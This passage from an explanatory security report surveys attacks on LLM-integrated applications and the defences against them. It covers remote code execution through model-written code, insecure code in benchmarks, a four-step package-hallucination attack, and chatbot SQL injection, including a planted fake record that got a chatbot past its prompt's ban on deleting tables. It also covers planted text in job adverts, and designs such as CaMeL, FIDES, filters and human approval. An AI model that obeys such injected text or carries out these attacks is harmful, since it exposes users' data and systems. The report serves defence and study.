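Individual cases do not show how common these flaws are. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, were the first to search systematically for remote code execution vulnerabilities. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from the functions in a framework's source code that run code, and traces the chain of calls back until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker could exploit each chain.

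Researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attacker to read and write files. The framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Most paths from a developer's function to the dangerous one were short, averaging two to about six steps, depending on the framework. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. The other three required a malicious file or a direct request to the software, so they did not depend on model output.

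Liu and colleagues bypassed the protections in some frameworks. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables, restricted the commands that model-written code could use, but they found ways around the restrictions. After LlamaIndex repaired its flaw, they bypassed the repair with a third-party library. They found no exploitable path in Auto-GPT, which ran each piece of code in a separate container, although other researchers had earlier found a way out of that container.

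They also attacked 51 public applications. They first checked whether each application really executed code, because a chatbot can invent a plausible result for a program it never ran. They set three tasks that language models of the time could hardly do without running a program, such as computing the hash of a random string, and required at least two correct answers. Twenty applications passed, and 16 of those were open to remote code execution. One more application was open to an attack on its database.

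| Result of the attack | Source code public | Source code not public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Failed: application did not work properly | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Failed: application limited what users could enter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Failed: application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Failed: application ran code with protection | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed: other reasons | 1 | 5 | 6 |

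The success rate of one in three applies to applications that Liu and colleagues chose because they used a vulnerable function or had descriptions resembling those of applications that did. A random sample would presumably give a much lower rate. Leaving out the 13 applications that did not work raises the rate to 45%. The frameworks and applications date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since repaired many of them.

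The failures correspond to the three conditions. Applications that limited what users could enter reduced outside influence, and those that could not run code had no interpreter to abuse. The two with protection ran the code in the user's own browser, where an attacker could harm only himself. Liu and colleagues found few such applications and suggest that developers dislike the slow startup and limited choice of libraries.

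Privileges made the successful attacks worse. In 14 of the 16 applications with remote code execution, the researchers could take lasting control of the server, and in four they could obtain full administrator rights, which two of those four were already running with. An attacker who controls a server can also harm its other users. On local copies of the applications, the researchers altered the program to give later visitors false answers or record the access keys they typed in.

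The researchers exploited seven of the 16 applications simply by asking them to run a command. In another seven, they had to overcome the model's instructions or refusals, and in the other two they had to escape restrictions on the code. Liu and colleagues noticed that long instructions from the framework sometimes protected an application by accident, apparently because they drew the model's attention away from the attacker's short request. This protection is unreliable, since rephrasing the request often defeated it.

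### Rare among reported flaws, but often severe

Ma and colleagues (May 2026) collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used in AI software, and five security researchers worked out by hand how an attacker would exploit each. Only 41 (1.4%) required the attack to involve a language model. Most of the others were flaws also found in ordinary software, such as letting a user read files outside a permitted folder.

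| How the model takes part | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Software runs code or expressions that the model wrote | 20 |
| Software runs database queries that the model wrote | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in its settings | 7 |
| Software displays the model's markup unsafely | 4 |
| Software reads or forwards structured output unsafely | 3 |

Other counts differ mainly because they use other definitions. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) classifies 98 of 529 vulnerabilities, or 18.5%, as specific to language models. But more than half of those 98 involve the handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets, and an attacker can often exploit a bad model file without the model producing any output. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation dominate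 GitHub security advisories, and concludes that AI software mostly inherits established types of weakness.

The 1.4% share probably understates the risk to users of commercial products. Ma and colleagues examined open-source components, so their collection could not include EchoLeak or SearchLeak, which affected a service that Microsoft hosts. This restriction may partly explain the small number of display flaws. They also excluded cases without enough evidence that the model was involved.

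Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 51.2% had a "critical" severity rating, a larger share than in any collection of other flaws that Ma and colleagues compared them with. This makes sense because half of the 41 let an attacker run code, and such flaws receive high scores whatever their cause. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's summary and results give different figures.

Severity scores are also less exact than they look, because they depend on judgements about how an attack would work. They run from 0 to 10, with "critical" starting at 9. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that SearchLeak received 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the database, although Microsoft's separate rating system calls the flaw critical. OSV's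 *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives LangChain's serialisation flaw a score of 9.3. The National Vulnerability Database differed only on whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which lowered its score to 8.2.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether 20 combinations of AI coding agent and model could repair the flaws. The agents repaired flaws that involve a model less often than conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both. When an application exists to run model-written code, a successful repair must block the code an attacker wants to run while still allowing the code users need.

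## How often is code written by models unsafe?

Suppose a developer at the mail company asks a coding model for a customer login page. The developer checks that logging in works, and the company puts the page online. But the code stores passwords as plain text, so a thief who copies the database a year later can read them all. The flaw got into the product because the developer accepted the model's code. No attacker had sent the model anything, and no application had run its output immediately.

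OWASP separates the risk of insecure code written by models from improper output handling, which concerns the checks on output before it reaches another component. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines overreliance as trusting a model's output too much and failing to verify it, and lists insecure code as one example of the harm. The remedies also differ, because escaping markup protects a program that receives a model's output but doesn't fix flaws in code the model wrote.

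Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in OWASP's 2026 list. Practitioners had voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. The category covers false medical advice and invented court cases as well as insecure code, so its rank is weak evidence of how common insecure code is.

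### Testing programs by attacking them

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model's code works and how often an attacker could break it. It has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 web backends (the part of a web application that runs on the server) with 14 programming frameworks. A test runs as follows:

1. The model receives a formal description of the requests that the backend must answer, and writes the whole program.
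2. Functional tests check that the program does what the description requires.
3. Exploits written by experts attack the running program. Some only send requests, for example for a file outside the permitted folder. Others inspect what the program leaves behind, such as unprotected passwords in its database.
4. The program counts as correct if it passes every functional test, and as correct and secure if every exploit also fails.

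One task is to write a calculator that receives an expression as text. The shortest solution in most languages is to run the expression as code, the same flaw that LangChain's mathematics chain had. Secure calculators were 15.1% longer than exploitable ones, but across all tasks secure code was only 5% longer on average.

Vero and colleagues tested eleven models, and exploits succeeded against around half of the working programs the models wrote. Those models are now old. The most recent leaderboard figures, which Farinha read on 4 October 2026, are in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). They cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with three prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

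| Model and prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Working programs that an exploit broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reminder (2025 paper) | 45% | 22% | 51% |
| o1, no reminder (2025 paper) | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| o3-mini, no reminder (2025 paper) | 61% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reminder | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told to follow security best practices | 85% | 66% | 22% |
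| Claude Opus 4.5, told which weaknesses to avoid | 81% | 69% | 15% |

Without a reminder, Claude Opus 4.5 writes working programs far more often than o3-mini, but its working programs are only slightly less likely to be exploitable than o3-mini's. The share of working programs that are exploitable (last column) matters most to a company that ships whatever passes its functional tests.

Farinha also ran the newer Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent on the 28 backends in two Python frameworks. Exploits succeeded against 7 of the 23 working programs (30%) in one framework and 6 of the 24 (25%) in the other. The samples are small, and testing in Python favours the model. In 2025, o1 wrote fewer working programs in less popular frameworks, and a higher share of those working programs were vulnerable. The leading models of October 2026 are newer than both Claude models and may do better.

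An exploit can find only the weakness it targets, so the true share of vulnerable programs may be higher than measured. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used software to generate new exploits for the same backends, and these flagged more programs as insecure than the human-written ones did. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound. The measured share may also be too high, because Farinha reports that in two of the 28 backends the security tests always end without a result, so no program can count as secure there. If so, even a perfect model would score only about 93%.

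Security companies publish newer figures, but these differ widely. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first among eleven new models, with a pass rate of 68% on security tasks. The same model, used through the code editor Cursor, also ranks first in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, but only 24.0% of its solutions are secure, while 84.9% are functionally correct. Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, Not Codex* gives these figures as 23.5% and 87.2%. The tasks and scoring evidently affect the results more than the model does. Both companies sell security products, so their figures are best treated as a reason to look at the underlying tests. Even so, their results and BaxBench's both indicate that models in 2026 still write a lot of insecure code.

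### Is it worse than human code?

BaxBench doesn't show whether models write less secure code than people do, because it has no human baseline. Programmers given the same description, with no mention of security, might also store passwords insecurely. A figure of 35% shows that the code needs checking, but not that a company would be safer hiring someone to write it.

Studies of public repositories compare code written by models with code written by people, though with cruder measures of security. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) looked for signs of common weaknesses in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. No type of weakness was significantly more common in pull requests from AI agents as a whole than in those from people. Passwords or keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The rate varied considerably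 between agents, though, and was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% each for Codex and Cursor.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code probably written by AI with similar human code and found that the security differences depended on the programming language. Changes made with AI were smaller but needed more follow-up work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones. Changes by the three agents it examined also came just before a human bug fix to the same file less often than chance would predict. Both results are evidence about defects in general, and a security flaw may sit in a program for years before anyone undoes or fixes the code.

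These findings are compatible with BaxBench's because the benchmark tests unreviewed model output, while repositories contain code that people chose to submit or keep. People may also give agents easier or less sensitive work. A fair comparison would randomly assign the same tasks to programmers with and without an agent, then test the resulting code with attacks.

Such an experiment would also show whether people notice the flaws. Farinha cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is direct evidence of overreliance, but assistants have changed too much since then for it to establish whether developers still rely on them too much in 2026.

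### Reminders, scanners and repairs

When the prompt included a general instruction to follow security best practices, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs that exploits could break fell from 35% to 22%. Functional correctness fell by less than two percentage points, so there is little reason to leave the instruction out. In tests by Vero and colleagues in 2025, the same instruction helped reasoning models but made no significant difference to the other models. The most plausible explanation is that a model has to work out which dangers apply to a task before a general warning is useful.

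Naming specific security risks in the prompt works even better. BaxBench's third prompt lists the weaknesses that its exploits test, but Vero and colleagues call this unrealistic because a developer could rarely anticipate them all. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to identify the risks of each task. In one Python test, 90.8% of programs were safe with this guidance, compared with 40.1% when the guidance named randomly chosen weaknesses. The gain therefore came from naming relevant risks, not just from mentioning security.

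Farinha tried a third approach, which selects requirements for each task from a security manual without access to the tests. On 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that passed all tests of both kinds rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. On BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 18 correct and secure programs out of 28 with the requirements and 17 without them.

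Part of the functional loss came from the tests. One BaxBench test logs in with the password "pass1", so a program that requires at least eight characters fails it. Farinha reran the programs written by Opus 4.7 with more realistic test values. In one framework, the version with requirements then scored 20 and the other version scored 17. In the other framework, both scored 19. But Farinha wrote the manual, built the tool that delivers it, and chose the new test values after seeing the first results, so somebody else should repeat the experiment.

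Static analysis, which examines code without running it, misses many flaws. Vero and colleagues ran the commercial scanner Snyk Code on 237 working programs written by o1. It missed 64 programs that their exploits had broken, probably a little over half of all the broken ones. It also flagged 25 programs that the exploits had not broken. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 16 were false alarms and seven had real flaws that the exploits had missed. The other two concerned limits on the number of requests, which operators often set outside the program. A scanner is a useful addition to testing, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a program is secure. The comparison somewhat favours the exploits, because the researchers had used the same scanner when designing them.

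Giving a model more steps, or a second model to check its work, has helped less than one might expect. When Vero and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside OpenHands, a coding agent, its share of correct and secure programs fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. When both were given the list of tested weaknesses, the agent reached 39.0% and the model alone 35.4%. *AutoBaxBuilder* similarly found that agent software improves scores slightly without closing the security gap. An agent that can run its own code can see that a login fails, but storing a password as plain text produces no visible error.

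*MACGen* (2026) tests a team of cooperating agents on BaxBench, but with models such as GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-8B, so its results are weak evidence of how much a second model would help a strong one. The repair tests by Ma and colleagues give reason for caution, since most of the patches failed either the security tests or the functional ones. Human reviewers do not reliably catch the remaining flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that security patches by AI agents often contain the same few weaknesses, including injection flaws, and that projects accept many of these patches anyway. Rejections are often due to inactivity or missing tests.

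### Packages that do not exist

Generated code can also be unsafe because of what it tells the developer to install. Most programs use packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, explain how an attacker could use this:

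1. Ask a popular model many ordinary programming questions and collect the package names it recommends.
2. Look them up in the registry and keep those that don't exist.
3. Register one of these names and upload a package that contains malicious code.
4. Wait for the model to recommend the same name to a developer, whose computer may run the malicious code during installation.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models. The prompts were based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and descriptions of real packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

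These figures are shares of package names, not of programs. Only 7% of the output contained explicit installation commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages the code needed and, separately, which packages the task needed. This method probably produced more names than a developer would see.

The attack depends on the same false name coming up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can easily find the persistent names by repeating prompts. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so the attacker would do best to use the same model as the intended victims.

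The security researcher Lanyado showed in an earlier demonstration that the attack is feasible. He registered a package under a name that models had invented, and people downloaded it and included it in other software. Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor OWASP, which describes the attack as a scenario, identifies a victim of a criminal version. The last two steps are familiar, though, from attacks in which the name of a malicious package resembled that of a real one. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks of this kind over six years.

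The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, so its rates should not be applied to current models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is more recent but includes some very small models. The eight models it tested invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Wrongly counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%, so these rates depend heavily on how packages are counted. Always choosing the most probable token reduced the rate to 19.3%, and giving the models retrieved information reduced it to 11.5%.

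Models can also check their own suggestions to some extent. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names from the models' own code were real, three were right more than 75% of the time. Looking a name up in the registry is more accurate, but only until an attacker registers the invented name. A coding agent that tries to install the package would then get malware instead of an error. A company can avoid relying on either check by letting developers and agents install only packages that someone has already reviewed.

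## How can model output be handled safely?

Model output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the model's context. If the mail assistant drafts a reply from a colleague's notes and a stranger's email, the company should treat the draft as if the stranger had written it, because the stranger may have influenced any part of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turns this rule into labels that software can check. Each piece of data is labeled as trusted or untrusted and has a list of permitted readers. Text that a model writes from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people on every piece's list may read it.

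The rule sets an upper limit on trust. Models sometimes misread requests even when all the text in the context comes from trusted sources, so their output may still need checking.

### What the receiving software can do

Validation means checking that output matches what the receiving component expects before using it. If a form needs a delivery date, the software can accept only dates in the next twelve months. This blocks output such as a file path that leads out of the permitted folder, but not a plausible date that is wrong.

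Encoding rewrites the characters that a receiving component would otherwise interpret. For a web page, the software replaces "<" with "&amp;lt;", so the browser displays a script instead of running it. The encoding has to suit the receiver. Encoding for a web page leaves "; rm report.txt" unchanged, so it gives no protection if the text goes to a shell.

An allowlist permits only what is on it and blocks everything else. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a customer-service chatbot that can only choose among fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order. An attacker can at most make it choose the wrong action. An allowlist of web addresses stops a page from sending data to an attacker's server, unless a permitted site forwards requests, as in EchoLeak. Strict lists also block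 legitimate actions. In a small test of payments in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an allowlist reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The two models in the test had resisted every attack without the allowlist.

A sandbox runs model-written code in an isolated environment, which keeps the code from taking over the server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the code can still leak any data it receives, for example through a chart it draws. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires, so an assistant that only drafts replies gets no permission to send them. This limits the damage when the other measures fail.

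### Securing a database assistant

Suppose an online bookshop lets customers ask about books and orders in ordinary language, and a model turns each question into a query in SQL, the language most such databases use. In a parameterised query, the developer writes a command such as

SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?

and the customer supplies only the value for the question mark. This protects the database because the developer fixed the command in advance. If the model writes the whole query, an attacker can influence the command itself. "DROP TABLE users", which deletes a table, is a valid command with no separate value to protect. The attacker does not even need to know SQL. As *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out, the model will translate a plain-language request into a working query.

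In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested this on a job-listing site with a chatbot built on LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times, then repeated the attacks on a bookshop application to test four defences.

| Attack | Success rate on the job site | Defences that stopped it |
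|---|---|---|
| Ask the chatbot to delete a table | 100% | Restricted account |
| Ask it to change a user's phone number | 100% | Restricted account |
| Ask for every user's details | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | 100% | Restricted account |
| Read another user's details although the prompt forbids it | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
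| Plant text in a job advert that makes the chatbot say there are no jobs | 60–100% | Second model as a filter |
| Plant text in an advert that makes it change a user's email address | 100% | Restricted account, or second model |

Telling the model what not to do gave little protection. When the prompt forbade changes to the database, the chatbot refused a direct request to ignore its instructions, but it complied when the attacker put a made-up record before the same request, showing that the chatbot had already deleted the table. An attacker could read another user's data just by claiming to be that user.

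These models are now old. GPT-4 was already harder to fool than the others, and Pedro and colleagues could not reproduce the email-address attack on it. Current models would probably resist many of these exact messages, but a company should not rely on that when the database can enforce the restriction itself.

The bookshop could secure its assistant in four steps:

1. **A read-only account.** The assistant connects through an account that can read the tables it needs but cannot change them. This stops deletions and alterations, whatever the model writes.
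2. **Row-level permissions.** Pedro and colleagues' software rewrote each query to replace a sensitive table with only the current user's rows. A request for everyone's email address then returned one address. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. PostgreSQL and some other databases can enforce such rules themselves. The customer's identity must come from the login, and no query may be able to change it. This needs care in PostgreSQL, where even a read-only query can change some session settings, including one that a developer might use to store the customer's number.
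3. **Approved query forms.** The developer writes a set of queries with blanks, and the model chooses one and fills them in. Parameterised queries then work again because the command is fixed. The assistant can no longer answer questions that nobody anticipated.
4. **Limits on cost.** A query that changes nothing can still overload the server. The bookshop in the study had 2,004,568 reviews, so a query that pairs every review with every other would produce about four trillion rows. The database should stop queries that run too long, and the application should limit how many rows and queries each question can use.

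A customer could still plant a false instruction in a book review. The query that retrieves the review is legitimate, so none of the four steps blocks it, and the assistant may give other customers a false answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing the results with ordinary code and never showing them to a model, but the assistant then cannot summarise reviews or judge whether it has found enough to answer the question.

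The fourth defence Pedro and colleagues tested is to load the user's own data into the context in advance. This avoids some queries but becomes expensive when there is a lot of data.

### A correct format can still carry harmful content

Developers can force a model to follow a fixed format by letting it choose only tokens that fit. A payment request will then always have a payee and an amount in the right places, but the payee may still be the attacker. Langroid's flaw likewise involved output that was correctly formatted but unsafe.

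The less information an output format can carry, the more protection it gives. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among eight options carries three, and a free-text field can carry new instructions. One bit cannot deliver a prompt injection, so Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let software act on a yes-or-no answer taken from an untrusted email. But an attacker may only need to control that one answer. If the question is whether an invoice matches an order, a false "yes" gets the invoice paid.

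### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds the trust rule into the design of an agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send Anna the delivery date from a supplier's latest email. Based on the descriptions by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

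1. A planning model receives the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a complete program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, finds the date in the email. The software stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never reads.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks whether its security policy allows data from that source to go to that recipient.

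The program might look like this:

```
email = latest_email("supplier")
date = isolated_model("Find the delivery date", email)
send_email("anna@company.example", date)
```

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a search for salaries or replace Anna's address, because the program was finished before any model read the email. The instruction can still make the second model return a false date or a misleading message. In security terms, the plan protects control flow (which actions run, and in what order) but not data flow (the values those actions use). The policy in step 4, which someone has to write, is meant to protect data flow.

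Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy, completed 59 but let 24 attacks through. *Kairos* (2026) also found almost no successful attacks and low task completion when it tested CaMeL with three models.

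Both papers propose rival systems, so their figures may not show CaMeL at its best. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, explains that the planning model has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, and that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions do not include it. A test that leaves this information out would understate what CaMeL can do.

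Some of the lost functionality is unavoidable in this design. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, no model can write the plan without reading the email. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model read such data, but the software then treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. With GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed 75% of AgentDojo's office tasks and FIDES completed 59%. For banking tasks, the figures were 98.8% and 52.5%. About 44% of the banking tasks cannot be planned without reading such data, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

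FIDES reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero by the researchers' own count, but AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three. The researchers excluded cases in which the software blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack only altered text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still have changed what a message said.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to secure designs, because in practice an ordinary agent has to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each system could finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the planning model information about the policies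 so that it can avoid breaking them. The argument is persuasive for a company that would insist on approvals anyway, but a company that lets its agents run unsupervised still loses functionality by adopting one of these designs.

Tracking data also misses some leaks. If a program sends a message only when a salary exceeds €100,000, the recipient learns something about the salary even though the message does not contain it. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent these indirect leaks because that would block too many useful actions. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, add that software needs to follow data that a model has reworded, that has influenced a decision, or that returns from memory in a later session. Both CaMeL and FIDES also rely on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, so neither protects against a malicious tool description.

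Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to secure, because the same click can close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent into a harmful branch. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement could imitate one and lead the agent to a malicious site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) restricts the data as well as the plan by checking the agent's web requests and tool calls. Many other programs have no common interface for checking what an action means.

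### Filters that use another model

A second model can inspect output, or the data that goes into it, and block anything suspicious. Pedro and colleagues built a filter of this kind that stopped both attacks that relied on planted text. It added about 0.4 seconds per query. They call it a partial measure because an attacker can also try to manipulate the filter.

A filter that prevents attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *CT0* (2026) tested filters on 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks. With one model as the filter, successful attacks fell from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the number of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 23 to 13. With another model, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The attacks were not designed to fool the filter, so this second result may overstate how well it protects the agent.

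Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study that defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and 12 other defences with similar ease. Preliminary results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) suggest that rules enforced outside the model hold up better, but the results cover only one such defence, which is not CaMeL. A filter is therefore worth using alongside these rules, but not in place of them.

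### Approval by people

Asking a person to approve each risky action is less safe than it seems, because people stop reading the requests when they get too many. In a survey of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do.

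These figures show that a record of approvals is weak evidence of safety, although they describe reported habits and failures and do not measure how often a reviewer would approve a real attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly notes that software practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Approval requests should give reviewers more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show only the raw command. For an outgoing email, the assistant could show the recipient, the full text and the source of each part, and ask for extra confirmation if the action cannot be undone. Attackers can hide data in characters that do not appear on the screen, so software should remove these before the reviewer sees the request. Reviewers also need to know what the agent has already done, because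 a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, an agent that copies salaries into a spreadsheet could expose them if it later shares the spreadsheet.

Fewer approval requests would probably help more. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, which replaces ten approvals if the email lists ten tasks. But if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in that email, the agent will trust it too.

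### Why some risk remains

The strictest of these measures limit what the output can contain or trigger, but many useful assistants need freedom in both. A summary, for example, has to be free text, so its reader may believe a false statement that an attacker planted, even if the web page encodes every character correctly. An agent with broad permissions, such as reading every file and emailing anyone, can do harm in many ways that those permissions allow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower tasks.

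Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the company new bank details. The assistant summarises the message accurately, as plain text, and takes no action. An employee who trusts the summary may still send the next payment to the fraudster, so the company should confirm the change by calling a number it already has for the supplier.
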